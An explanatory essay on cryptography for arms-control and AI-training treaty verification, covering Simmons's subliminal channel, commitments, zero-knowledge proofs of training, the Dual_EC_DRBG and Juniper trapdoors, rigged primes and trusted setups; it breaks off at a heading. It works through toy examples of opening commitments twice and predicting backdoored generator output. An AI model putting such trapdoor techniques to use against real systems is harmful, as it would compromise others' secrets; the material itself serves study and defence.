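# Trusted Setups, Backdoored Parameters and Long-Lived Cryptography in Treaty Verification

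## What treaty verification asks of cryptography

Treaty verification means checking that the parties to a treaty comply with it. In arms control, this often depends on the facts a state most wants to keep secret, such as where its missiles are or how a warhead works. Cryptography, the mathematics of protecting and authenticating information, partly solves this problem by letting a state show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The state that shows its compliance is the *prover*, and the state that checks is the *verifier*. In a mutual treaty, each state is both. Researchers have proposed such methods for nuclear warheads and, more recently, for agreements that limit the training of AI models. But the two states are rivals, so each has reason to rig the mathematics, conceal a weakness in it, or store today's encrypted messages until it can decrypt them.

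### The missile count and the hidden channel

In 1978 the United States was considering a protocol that would let the Soviet Union count Minuteman missiles, the American land-based intercontinental missiles, in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were full. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, found a flaw in the plan. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts the episode, and a retelling on ScienceBlogs explains how the protocol would have worked. Each silo would hold a sealed unit with a sensor, a transmitter and a Soviet-made cryptographic module. Trucks would shuttle missiles and dummy loads between the silos, so that any location the Soviets discovered would soon be out of date. The Soviets would query all 1,000 units, and no more than 100 could report a missile.

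The answers passed through American hands, so the Soviets needed proof that nobody had altered them. The Americans wanted to read every answer before it left to make sure it contained nothing else. An ordinary cipher cannot meet both demands, because anyone who has the key to read a message can also write one. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a solution that uses a cipher with two keys. The unit encrypts with a secret key, and the host country holds only the key that decrypts, so it can check each message in advance but cannot forge one. Digital signatures rely on the same separation of keys.

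The host can decrypt the message to confirm that it is the expected one, but the flaw is that several ciphertexts may decrypt to the same message. If a unit has two secret keys that both match its public key, its choice between them carries one bit of information that the host never sees. Ten such bits are enough to identify any one of 1,000 silos. Simmons named this a *subliminal channel*.

A small example using the signature scheme that Taher ElGamal published in the mid-1980s shows a roomier version. "Modulo 23" means dividing by 23 and keeping the remainder. The prime 23 and the base 5 are public. The Soviet unit holds the secret key 7, and its public key is 17, because 5⁷ leaves 17 modulo 23. To sign the message 10, which might stand for "no missile", the unit picks a random number r that shares no factor with 22 except 1. It computes x = 5ʳ modulo 23, then solves 10 = 7x + ry modulo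 22 for y. The signature is the pair (x, y). Anyone can check it by confirming that 17ˣ × xʸ leaves the same remainder modulo 23 as 5¹⁰, which is 9.

An honest unit that draws r = 3 gets the signature (10, 2), which passes. Suppose the unit instead sets r = 9 to report the number 9 secretly. Then x = 5⁹ = 11 modulo 23, and the equation 10 = 77 + 9y modulo 22 gives y = 17. This signature also passes the check, since 17¹¹ leaves 22, 11¹⁷ leaves 14, and 22 × 14 = 308 leaves 9. The Soviets know the secret key 7, so they can solve the same equation for r by computing (10 − 77) ÷ 17 modulo 22, which gives 9. The Americans could find r by trial with numbers this small, but not with numbers of realistic size. If the unit encrypts its secret report before using it as r, the report looks exactly like an honest random choice.

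A receiver who can read this channel holds the signing key and could forge signatures. That is a drawback between ordinary correspondents, but it would not have mattered in the silos, because the Soviets owned both ends. A cruder method does not need a shared key. The unit tries one random number after another until ten bits of the signature match the silo's number, which takes about a thousand attempts.

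Simmons's account of the treaty background is less certain. The ScienceBlogs blogger could not reconstruct the original attack, and remarks that Simmons's chapter reproduces drawings from notes that Simmons no longer understood. A reader of the blog objected that SALT II, the 1979 arms limitation agreement, did not require any reduction of Minuteman missiles. Simmons may have confused them with the MX, another American missile of the period. The 1985 paper, however, traces the host's checking problem to plans for a comprehensive nuclear test ban. By Simmons's account, the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking service, thought the attack sound in theory but easy to prevent in practice, and the missile shell game was abandoned because of its cost. These doubts about the history do not affect the mathematics, which the 1985 paper sets out in full and which anyone can repeat with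 the numbers above.

Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature*, closed most of the gap by having the host randomize the numbers the unit sends. The unit shows that its message is genuine by answering random questions, and each round begins with a number the unit chooses, which could carry a hidden message. The host multiplies this number by a random one of its own before passing it on, and adjusts the unit's later answer by a matching factor. The receiver's check still succeeds, but every number that arrives now contains randomness the unit could not predict. The host cannot forge anything because it lacks the secret key.

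The unit can still leak information. It can send one bit by breaking off the exchange, though the host notices this. Timing and modulation can carry information that the mathematics does not cover. The unit's maker also chooses its public key and can pick one that contains a message. Desmedt had a theoretical remedy for this but described it as complicated.

### The tools, in two cases

The missile plan needed only authentic messages, but newer proposals need more. In one, a state hands over a sealed, site-by-site declaration of its warheads and opens parts of it to inspectors over the years. In another, a state that has trained an AI model in secret wants to prove that the training used no more computation than a treaty allows, without revealing the model or the data.

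A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, so that nobody can find two files with the same value. If the state changes one digit in its warhead declaration and hashes it again, the new value looks unrelated to the old one. Files with the same value do exist, as Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) show in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* with the example of SHA-256, a common hash function with 256-bit values. There are more 257-bit files than 256-bit values, so some of those files must share a value. The function's security depends on nobody knowing how to find such a pair.

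A *digital signature* is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The pair (10, 2) above is an example. A ministry that signs its sealed declaration cannot later disown it.

A hash alone does not keep a warhead count secret. If a site can hold between 0 and 500 warheads, the verifier can hash all 501 possible entries and see which one matches. A *commitment* prevents this. The state adds a long random number to the entry before hashing, hands over the result, and later opens the commitment by revealing the entry and the random number. The commitment must be *hiding*, so that the verifier learns nothing before the opening, and *binding*, so that a state that committed to 42 warheads cannot open the commitment as 30. A state with 1,024 sites can combine its commitments in a Merkle tree, hashing them in pairs, then hashing the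 results in pairs, until a single value is left. To show one site's entry, it opens that site's commitment and reveals ten intermediate hashes. Merkle trees are also used in proofs about AI. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes provers that commit to a model's weights (the numbers it has learned) with a short fingerprint and open it at chosen positions.

A cryptographic commitment prevents a state from changing its declaration undetected, but the declaration may still be false, so inspectors have to count what was declared. Proposals such as a cryptographic escrow for warhead declarations depend on both the commitment and the inspections.

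A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Suppose the prover wants to show that it knows the secret 7 behind the public key 17, which is 5⁷ mod 23. It picks a random number, 6, and sends the verifier 5⁶ mod 23, which is 8. The verifier then tosses a coin. On heads, the prover reveals 6, and the verifier checks that 5⁶ mod 23 is 8. On tails, the prover reveals 6 + 7 = 13, and the verifier checks that 5¹³ and 8 × 17 both equal 21 mod 23. The verifier learns nothing about the 7 because it sees either the random number or the sum, never both.

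*Soundness* is the guarantee that a false statement has only a negligible probability of passing verification. An impostor in the coin game can prepare an answer for heads or for tails but not both, since anyone with both answers could subtract them and obtain the secret. The impostor survives one toss with probability one half, and twenty tosses with a probability of about one in a million. In the AI case, the statement is much larger, such as "the computation fixed in this commitment is a correct training run, and its operations add up to less than the limit", but the sequence of commitment, random challenge and answer is the same. Practical systems usually replace the coin with the output of a hash function, so that the prover can produce the whole proof without the verifier present. Most of these systems are technically *arguments*, meaning that soundness holds only against a prover with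 limited computing power.

*Public parameters* are the constants that all users of a scheme must share, such as the prime 23 and the base 5 in the examples. Somebody has to choose them, and the two states would have to agree on them before the first declaration.

### How far proofs of training had come by 2026

Proofs of AI training exist, but they cover only small models or small parts of the training of large ones. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this is because training runs for a long time, carries state from each step to the next, often uses randomness, and takes orders of magnitude more computation than producing a single answer with a finished model.

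Garg and colleagues formulated the zero-knowledge proof of training in 2023 and built one for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Kaizen extended the method to an image-recognition network, and *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) extended it to a recurrent network, which processes sequences such as text. Proofs for larger models cover less. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves single steps of low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves a finished model's weights frozen and trains small added matrices. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does not prove any of the training. Instead, the trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts them.

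| System | What one proof covers | Parameters | Proving time | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Training of a logistic regression | about 1,000 | 600 s | Liang and colleagues |
| Kaizen | One training iteration, image network | 10.1 million | 882 s | Liang and colleagues |
| SUMMER | One training iteration, recurrent network | 12 million | 70.1 s | Li and Fan |
| zkLoRA | One fine-tuning step on one data sample | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 s | Liao and colleagues |
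| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on 512 tokens of text | 1.1 to 1.5 billion; 13 billion | 41 to 59 s; 131 s | Liang and colleagues |

The machines and security levels differ, so the times allow only a rough comparison. Checking is fast in all the lower rows: 20 milliseconds for SUMMER, under four seconds for zkLoRA, and under half a second for zkLLMPoT. Proving takes far longer. The zkLoRA times exclude the 156 to 554 seconds needed to make the commitments, and Xia and colleagues report that a proof takes about a thousand times as long as the fine-tuning step itself. At the slowest zkLoRA rate, proving 100,000 steps would take one processor about 288 days. A full training run of a large model changes all the weights and uses far more than one sample per step.

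Xia and colleagues attribute the computational overhead to a mismatch between AI and cryptography. AI chips multiply 8- or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems calculate with integers of about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, so proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model means allocating about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. This fits on a single processor only because the system handles one layer at a time.

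The zkLLMPoT approach avoids these burdens and may be the sensible choice for many audits. But it does not verify compliance with a limit on computation, because a model's score on test texts does not determine how much computing went into the model. Its proving times are also sums of separately measured operations, and nobody timed a complete proof.

More efficient proofs would not establish compliance on their own either, because they cover only the runs that a state declares. To show that no run exceeded the limit, a state would have to prove what all of its chips were doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes such an accounting, in which the verified workloads must add up to the full capacity of the data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which sorts methods of treaty verification by feasibility, rates cryptographic proofs of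 training as still requiring research and development.

No treaty in force uses zero-knowledge proofs, whether for warheads or AI. Negotiators who wanted to include them would have little to cite, because Balan and colleagues found in 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs had no widely adopted standard, whereas several bodies have issued standards for digital signatures.

### Who gains when a guarantee fails

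A cheating prover wants binding or soundness to fail. If binding fails, a state that sealed a count of 42 warheads can open the entry as 30 once it knows which site the inspectors will visit. If soundness fails, it can prove that an oversized training run stayed under the limit. A spying verifier wants hiding or zero knowledge to fail, so that it can read the whole warhead declaration without an inspection or extract model weights from a proof meant to conceal them. Each state in a mutual treaty is both prover and verifier, so a state that discovers a weakness may be able to use it both to cheat and to spy, and may have little reason to report it.

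Work on AI audits tends to assume a verifier less adversarial than a rival state. In the threat model of Liang and colleagues, the trainer may cheat in any way, but the auditor follows the procedure and at most tries to learn something from the messages it receives. A rival state might choose its questions to extract information. For example, one audit that zkLLMPoT supports measures how well a model predicts a single text, and an unusually good score suggests that the text was in the training data. Even a perfectly zero-knowledge proof would reveal this score, because the score is part of the statement being proved. A treaty would therefore have to limit which questions the verifier may ask.

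Even if the list of questions is well drafted, the underlying mathematics can still fail. Both zkLoRA and zkLLMPoT use commitments that are binding only while nobody can compute discrete logarithms, which in the toy example means recovering the exponent 7 from the public key 17. Liang and colleagues calculate about 127 bits of security for their proofs, so a false value has roughly a one in 2¹²⁷ chance of passing. Almost all of that risk comes from the discrete logarithm assumption, because the chance of cheating by luck alone is below one in 2²⁰⁹. Three different events could invalidate the assumption.

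*Trapdoored parameters* are constants whose maker knows a secret relation between them. This relation lets the maker open a commitment to two different values. The scheme stays secure against everyone else, and public study of the algorithm reveals no flaw.

*Secret cryptanalysis* is possible without any influence over the choice of constants. If one state finds a fast way to compute discrete logarithms and does not publish it, honestly chosen parameters give the other side no protection.

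A *later break* comes from methods or machines that neither side has when the treaty begins. The main example is a large quantum computer. By then, the prover may no longer benefit from forging a proof about an old inspection. But a verifier that kept every message can read declarations the other state sealed decades earlier, if the hiding relied on a problem that has since become easy to solve.

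## Parameters with a hidden key, and the Dual_EC_DRBG case

A *trapdoored parameter* is a constant with a secret number that only its maker knows and has kept since choosing the constant. That number is the maker's whole advantage. By contrast, a bug is a mistake in the code that anyone who finds it can exploit and that a corrected program removes. A weak algorithm has a flaw that anyone clever enough can work out. A tampered device departs from its specification, so an inspector with a clean copy can find the difference. A scheme with a trapdoored parameter may have a respectable design, correct code and a device that matches its specification exactly.

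### A commitment with two openings

The Pedersen commitment, which Torben Pedersen introduced in the early 1990s, is the simplest case that matters for a treaty. Its public parameters are a prime and two bases, g and h. To commit to a number m, a state picks a random number r and publishes gᵐ × hʳ modulo the prime. Designers of proof systems like the scheme because multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the committed numbers. A state could therefore prove its total number of warheads without revealing the number at any single site.

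This example uses the prime 23, with g = 2 and h = 13. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat after 11 steps, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11. A state with three warheads at a site picks r = 4 and publishes 2³ × 13⁴ modulo 23. Since 13⁴ leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23, the product reduces to 8 × 18 = 144, which leaves a remainder of 6.

Now suppose that the same state chose h, and computed it as 2⁷, which is 128, or 13 modulo 23. It then knows that its commitment is 2 raised to the power m + 7r. With m = 3 and r = 4, the exponent is 31, or 9 modulo 11, and any other pair that gives 9 also opens the commitment. To claim five warheads, the state solves 5 + 7r = 9 modulo 11 and gets r = 10. The verifier computes 2⁵ × 13¹⁰ modulo 23, which is 9 × 16 = 144, finds 6 again and accepts.

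The verifier cannot tell by examining h whether anyone knows its secret exponent, because every possible h in this system is some power of 2. At realistic sizes, an outsider would have to compute a discrete logarithm to find the exponent. Anyone who saw two different openings of the same commitment could work it out, since 3 + 4x = 5 + 10x modulo 11 has the single solution x = 7. But a cheating state shows only one opening, which looks like an honest one.

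The trapdoor destroys binding but does not affect hiding. For each m from 0 to 10, exactly one r produces the commitment 6, so even someone who knows the trapdoor value 7 learns nothing about m from the commitment. This trapdoor helps a prover lie, whereas the suspected trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, the best-documented case, could help its holder spy.

### How Dual_EC_DRBG works

Cryptography uses many random numbers, such as the r in every commitment. Computers collect a little physical randomness and stretch it with a *pseudorandom number generator*, an algorithm that keeps a secret internal state and computes each output from it. Anyone who learns the state can compute all later outputs. Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is a generator that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, published in 2006. Bernstein,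 Lange and Niederhagen (2015) give the fullest account of its mathematics and history in *Dual EC*.

The generator works on an elliptic curve, the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a large prime. Adding two points by a fixed rule always gives another point on the curve, and sP means the sum of s copies of the point P. Computing sP from s and P is quick. No published method recovers s from P and sP on the curves in use, except with a large quantum computer.

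The standard fixes two points, P and Q. The state s is a 256-bit number in the basic version, and each step does two things with it:

- It computes the point sQ, takes the x-coordinate, drops the top 16 bits and releases the remaining 240 bits (30 bytes) as output.
- It computes the point sP and takes the x-coordinate as the next state.

An observer who sees the output can nearly reconstruct sQ. This is harmless unless someone can get from sQ to sP. Anyone who knows a number d with P = dQ can do so by multiplying sQ by d, because d × sQ = s × dQ = sP. The x-coordinate of sP is the next state.

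Powers modulo 23 can stand in for points on a curve. Let Q = 2, P = 13 and d = 7, so that P = Qᵈ, the same relation that made it possible to open the commitment twice. If the state is 5, the output is 2⁵ = 9 and the next state is 13⁵ = 4, both modulo 23. An eavesdropper who sees the output 9 and knows d can compute the next state as 9⁷ = 4, and then predict the next output, 2⁴ = 16.

The missing 16 bits barely slow the attack, because the attacker can try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values. About half give an x-coordinate with no point on the curve, which leaves some 32,000 candidates. The attacker multiplies each by d, computes what the generator would output next and discards the candidates whose prediction does not match the next two bytes of actual output. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng* (2007), tested this on a standard curve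 with a Q they had constructed. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output identified the state. Simple counting suggests that a wrong candidate should sometimes survive, but a few more bytes would remove it. Shumow and Ferguson proposed either dropping about half the bits of each output, which would leave too many values to try, or having each user draw a fresh random Q.

Attacking real software takes more guesswork, because programs do not publish neat 30-byte blocks. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, sends some random numbers openly at the start of a connection and derives its keys from others. Bernstein and colleagues summarise experiments they ran with a larger team in 2014 on software libraries that offered Dual EC. The team could not know d for the official points, so it replaced them with points for which it knew d. It then measured the longest time a 16-processor cluster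 needed to recover the state.

| Library | What the attacker must guess | Longest search |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE, C version | 16 bits | 0.04 minutes |
| RSA BSAFE, Java version | 32 bits | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, one connection only | about 34 bits | 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL, after the team repaired a fault | 16 bits, and the microsecond of the request | 83 minutes |

### The same trapdoor inside a treaty

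If a state used random numbers from Dual EC to commit to its warhead declaration, a rival that knew d could read the declaration. The rival would need one stretch of the generator's output that the state had made public, such as the random value at the start of an encrypted session. It could then compute the later outputs, including the r in the next commitment, until the generator took in fresh randomness that the rival could not guess.

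In the example above, the commitment is 6 and the rival predicts r = 4. The rival computes 13⁴ = 18 and divides 6 by 18 modulo 23. The result is 8, or 2³, so the site holds three warheads. With real parameters, the rival would try each possible warhead count in turn. The Pedersen scheme hides its contents perfectly only if r is unpredictable. A hash commitment fails in the same way if its random value is predictable.

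Predictable random numbers also break zero-knowledge proofs and signatures. In the coin game, a verifier that had predicted the prover's random 6 could subtract it from the revealed 13 to get the secret 7. Predicting the random number in an ElGamal signature likewise reveals the signing key, which the rival could use to forge messages in the other state's name. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the holder of d can do all this retroactively, on recordings of old connections. This matters for declarations meant to stay sealed for decades.

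A state can avoid the danger by drawing its secret numbers from its own generator, since the verifier's checks do not depend on where r came from. The danger is harder to avoid with shared equipment. A sealed unit that can use any random number can hide messages in the numbers it picks, as Simmons showed with the missile silos, so negotiators have a reason to prescribe the generator. The state that proposes the generator's constants may then be able to compromise everything the unit produces.

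### From draft to withdrawal

Dual EC entered the standards through committees that the public could hardly follow. In 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had a nearly finished draft on random number generators, and 19 of the 24 voting countries approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page alternative that contained Dual EC, with the P and Q that NIST later published. ISO's 2005 standard included Dual EC.

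On 27 October 2004 John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, emailed to ask where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop that July, answered that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key is the attacker's d. Johnson added that one could instead generate Q in a standard way, but the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not free to discuss it in public. Kelsey said ten years later that he had not seen at the time why this mattered.

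By January 2005, Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom had worked out the attack and filed a provisional patent application on it. The application covered ways to use the trapdoor, for instance to give the police access to encrypted traffic, and ways to avoid it. The full text appeared online in July 2006, but almost nobody noticed it until December 2013. Brown later wrote that he had wanted the possibility to be publicly known, "at first quietly". According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft also reported the attack to the American committee in 2005.

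The NSA replied that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way and that existing devices needed them. In his December 2013 slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey recalled that the threat did not seem real at the time. The standard kept the original points, although the obvious choice would have been to replace both with verifiably random ones. It allowed users to generate their own points, but as far as NIST knew, nobody did. Bernstein and colleagues explain that this is unsurprising because NIST's text advised against it and its certification rules accepted only the original points.

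Dual EC was also a poor generator by ordinary standards. It ran up to a thousand times slower than its alternatives, and in March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology showed that its outputs were measurably biased. Anyone could exploit this bias without using the trapdoor. Releasing far fewer bits per step would have removed the bias and closed the trapdoor, but NIST published the standard in June 2006 without fixing the bias.

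A March 2007 revision made the trapdoor more useful. The 2006 version let a program mix extra input, such as the time, into the state before each request. If an attacker had seen only one block of output, the observed point then no longer led to the next state, even with a correct guess of the input. The revision added one more state update after each request, before the new input came in. The attacker could compute that update with d and then had only to guess the input. NIST's stated purpose was to protect past outputs if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler and faster change that would have done this without helping the attacker.

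Shumow and Ferguson presented the attack in August 2007 at the cryptographers' annual conference in Santa Barbara. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. That November, Schneier advised readers of *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2007) not to use the generator under any circumstances. NIST answered that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would, and left the generator in the standard.

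Dual EC remained in use after this, although most cryptographers assumed it was finished. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *The strange story of "Extended Random"* and related posts that RSA Security had made it the default generator in BSAFE, a widely used cryptographic library, as early as 2004. On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica published reports based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. They described Bullrun, the agency's programme for defeating encryption, and a related project to influence commercial standards. NIST told users that month to stop using Dual EC. NIST's *Draft Special Publication 800-90A Revision 1*, dated 21 April 2014, removed it, and the final revision followed in 2015.

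In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015), Kelsey reported that NIST had gone wrong by relying on the NSA for knowledge of elliptic curves that its own staff lacked. The editing committee had also dismissed outside criticism, and one of its members had championed the generator. NIST promised to name NSA co-authors in future and to publish and answer every comment, but Kelsey thought such procedures were mostly not enough without more independent expertise.

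### What is known about the NSA's intent

Nobody has published the number d for the official points or shown, from outside the NSA, that the agency ever had it. Mathematics and experiment prove only that whoever made P and Q could have had d, and that d would have been enough to read real traffic. In April 2014, the team that included Bernstein posted an experiment in which they generated their own parameters and recovered data in practice. The next month, Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said that he had challenged critics to do this and that no one had done it.

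NIST's records and staff establish that the algorithm and its points came from the NSA. Johnson's email supports the further claim that a private key once existed, though he worked for a company and was passing on what he had heard.

The evidence on motive comes mainly from journalists. The *New York Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness, and quoted one that called the work on the international standard "a challenge in finesse". The article did not name Dual EC, but it described a 2006 standard in which two Microsoft cryptographers had found a fatal weakness in 2007, and no other standard fits that description. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE. Green read RSA's response as something like a denial, but not a clear one.

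In 2008 Margaret Salter of the NSA and a contractor, Eric Rescorla, proposed Extended Random, an addition to TLS that made each side publish more random data. Bernstein and colleagues calculate that it reduces the attack on Dual EC from about 2³¹ steps to about 2¹⁵, and they could find no sound reason for it. It never became a standard, but BSAFE contained it, and engineers later found it running in Canon printers. Green says that the NSA did not tell Rescorla why it wanted the extension. Green also warns that absolute proof is impossible in such cases, because some innocent explanation can always be made to fit.

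In 2014, George gave the innocent explanation that the NSA wanted the generator for its own systems and needed it in the standard so that its suppliers' products could pass certification. Schneier had written in 2007 that Dual EC made no sense as a trapdoor because it was public, rather obvious and too slow for anyone to choose willingly. The objection about speed is largely answered by BSAFE, which made Dual EC the default, so its users did not have to choose it.

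In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA director of research, wrote in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* that the agency should have dropped the generator once researchers had shown the potential for a trapdoor. A group of cryptographers replied in a 2015 letter to the *Notices* that Wertheimer had never directly denied that a back door existed. His article is also weak evidence of the agency's position because he had retired before submitting it, according to an NSA spokesperson's statement reported in the blog post *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II*.

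The case that the NSA built the trapdoor deliberately is strong but circumstantial. A treaty partner would not need to settle it. The NSA could have derived Q in a way that let everyone check that nobody knew d, but it chose not to. After that, no assurance could clear the constants, because a state that had kept the secret number could offer exactly the same evidence as one that had destroyed it.

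### Juniper: a stranger changes the lock

In December 2015, the American network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. Companies and government agencies used these devices for virtual private networks, which carry encrypted traffic between sites. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues used dozens of old versions of the software to reconstruct what had happened.

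Juniper itself had made the attack possible. In October 2008 it released a version that used Dual EC with its own Q, whose origin it has never explained. The output was supposed to pass through a second, conventional generator, which would have prevented the attack. But the loop that ran the second generator shared a counter with another routine. That routine set the counter to its final value before the loop began, so the loop never ran and the raw Dual EC output went directly to the rest of the system. The device sends some random values unencrypted, and the same release lengthened them from 20 bytes to 32. The attack needs at least 26. The release also made the device generate those values in advance, often before the secret keys for the same connection, so recording a single connection could be enough to decrypt it.

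In 2012 an intruder replaced Q in Juniper's source code, along with the stored answer that the device used to test itself. No other changes were needed, though someone later inserted a separate hidden password. Anyone who knew d for Juniper's original point lost access, and the intruder presumably gained it. Juniper shipped the intruder's constant to its customers for about three years. In 2013 it assured them that Dual EC posed no danger in its products because it used its own points and a second generator, but by then neither claim was true.

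Checkoway and colleagues could not compute the intruder's d, so they tested the attack by substituting a Q whose d they knew. They bought a NetScreen device, installed firmware containing their Q, and set up three kinds of encrypted connection. They decrypted each connection using only its recorded packets. Juniper's first repair had restored its old Q. The company did not promise to remove Dual EC until the press had covered the research.

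No test of the device's output could have revealed the change, because numbers generated with the intruder's Q look as random as numbers generated with Juniper's. By contrast, an ordinary flaw in Debian Linux had come to light partly because researchers could observe its effects from outside. Once people knew to look, comparing the constants quickly revealed the Juniper substitution. Inspectors of treaty equipment would therefore need an agreed copy of every constant and a way to read the constants out of the sealed unit. Comparing the two sets would detect an outsider's substitution, but it could not show whether the agreed constants already had a trapdoor.

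### Primes that hide their structure

A designer can also rig a large prime, which is less likely than P and Q to make people ask where it came from. In *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation*, Fried, Gaudry and colleagues (2016) built a 1024-bit prime for which they could compute discrete logarithms, while anyone without their secret would face the full difficulty of the problem.

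The *number field sieve* is the best general method for computing discrete logarithms modulo a large prime. It starts from two polynomials that share a root modulo the prime and searches for inputs where both polynomials' values factor entirely into small primes. Smaller coefficients give smaller values, which are more likely to factor this way. For an arbitrary prime, the known ways of finding the polynomials give fairly large coefficients. But a designer can choose polynomials with smaller coefficients first and compute the prime from them, as Daniel Gordon suggested in 1992.

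A small example uses the polynomial x² + x + 3 and the fraction 10/7. Substituting the fraction and multiplying by 7² to clear the denominators gives 100 + 70 + 147 = 317, which is prime. Modulo 317, the fraction 10/7 is a root of both x² + x + 3 and 7x − 10, so these two polynomials suit the sieve. The designer publishes 317 and keeps the polynomials secret. Fried and colleagues used a polynomial of degree six with coefficients of at most four digits and a linear one with two 51-digit coefficients. Making the prime took 12 hours on one processor core.

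The sieve's running time grows roughly as exp(c × (ln p)^(1/3) × (ln ln p)^(2/3)), where c is about 1.92 for an arbitrary prime p and about 1.53 for a prime with known convenient polynomials. By this rough formula, someone who knows the polynomials for a 1024-bit prime can run the sieve about 200,000 times faster. The computation took a little over two months on academic machines, or about 385 years of single-core time. Nearly all of that work depends only on the prime, so the team had to do it only once, and each further logarithm took about 80 minutes. For an ordinary 1024-bit prime, the computation would need special hardware estimated to cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

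To expose the trapdoor, an inspector would have to guess the degree-six polynomial, find its roots modulo the prime and check whether one of them equals a suitably small fraction. There are about 2⁸⁰ polynomials to try. A general attack on the scheme's 160-bit subgroup also takes about 2⁸⁰ steps, but each step is simpler, so finding the trapdoor is more work than breaking the scheme without it. The team looked for a shortcut and found none, though they did not prove that none exists. In 1992 a panel of cryptographers mostly agreed that an undetectable trapdoor of this kind would be hard to build. They were right at the time, because with the 512-bit primes then under discussion, the designer had too few polynomials to choose from to keep the trapdoor hidden.

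A rigged prime undermines even an honestly chosen Pedersen commitment. If two states drew h by public lottery, the state that supplied the prime could still compute x from h in an afternoon. Larger primes help, since by the same rough formula a trapdoored 2048-bit prime would take its maker over ten million times as much work to exploit as the 1024-bit one. The sieve does not work on standard elliptic curves at all. Fried and colleagues conclude that users can otherwise protect themselves only by insisting on verifiably random primes, which anyone can recompute from a published seed.

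Few users do insist. Fried and colleagues found no trapdoored prime in use, and did not expect to, because such primes are hard to detect. They did find over 900,000 web servers using parameters from RFC 5114, an internet standard that gives no seeds. France and China have standardised elliptic curves without justifying the constants in them, and researchers have raised similar doubts about a substitution table in Russia's ciphers. The blog post *The NSA, NIST and the AMS* reports that the NSA chose the curves in NIST's signature standard without a full explanation, and that Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, recommended changing the standard for this reason. Kelsey answered in 2015 that nobody knew of a significant attack on those curves, but this was also true of Dual EC's points for anyone who did not have d.

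## Trusted setups: who may know the secret

The NSA could have avoided the trapdoor in Dual EC by deriving Q in a way that left nobody knowing d. Some of the most compact zero-knowledge proof systems do not allow this, because somebody has to pick a secret number, usually written τ (tau), compute the public parameters from it and then destroy τ. This procedure is a *trusted setup*, and anyone who keeps τ can prove false statements. Two rival states would therefore have to decide which of them, if either, may know τ.

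### Why short proofs need a secret number

The best-known systems of this kind are Groth16, published by Jens Groth in 2016, and PLONK, published in 2019. A Groth16 proof consists of three points on elliptic curves, or 128 bytes on a common curve, however long the computation is. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trusted setups by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, explains that developers accept the risk because systems without a secret still have much longer proofs, slower checking or both.

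In both systems, the prover records every intermediate value of the computation and encodes these values in polynomials A, B and C. In Groth16, the computation is correct exactly when A(X) × B(X) − C(X) is a multiple of a fixed polynomial Z(X). Checking this in full would take as long as redoing the computation, so the verifier checks it at a single random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at a million points at most, and the systems calculate modulo a prime of about 256 bits. A false equation therefore has less than one chance in 2²³⁰ of holding at the chosen point.

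This works only if the prover does not know the point in advance, since it could otherwise choose polynomials that fit only there. Groth16 uses τ as the point and gives the prover only disguised powers of it. PLONK uses τ in its commitment scheme and draws the test point from a hash function after the prover has committed to its polynomials.

The two bases of a Pedersen commitment need no secret, because anyone can hash two public strings into the group and nobody then knows how the results are related. But τ has to appear in a series of numbers, g^τ, g^(τ²) and so on. Hashing gives numbers with unrelated exponents, and no known method produces the successive powers of τ as exponents without knowing τ. *Polynomial Commitment Schemes*, an online textbook chapter, adds that nobody has proved such a method impossible.

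As with the secret number behind Dual EC, the maker of the parameters cannot prove that it destroyed τ.

### A commitment to a polynomial

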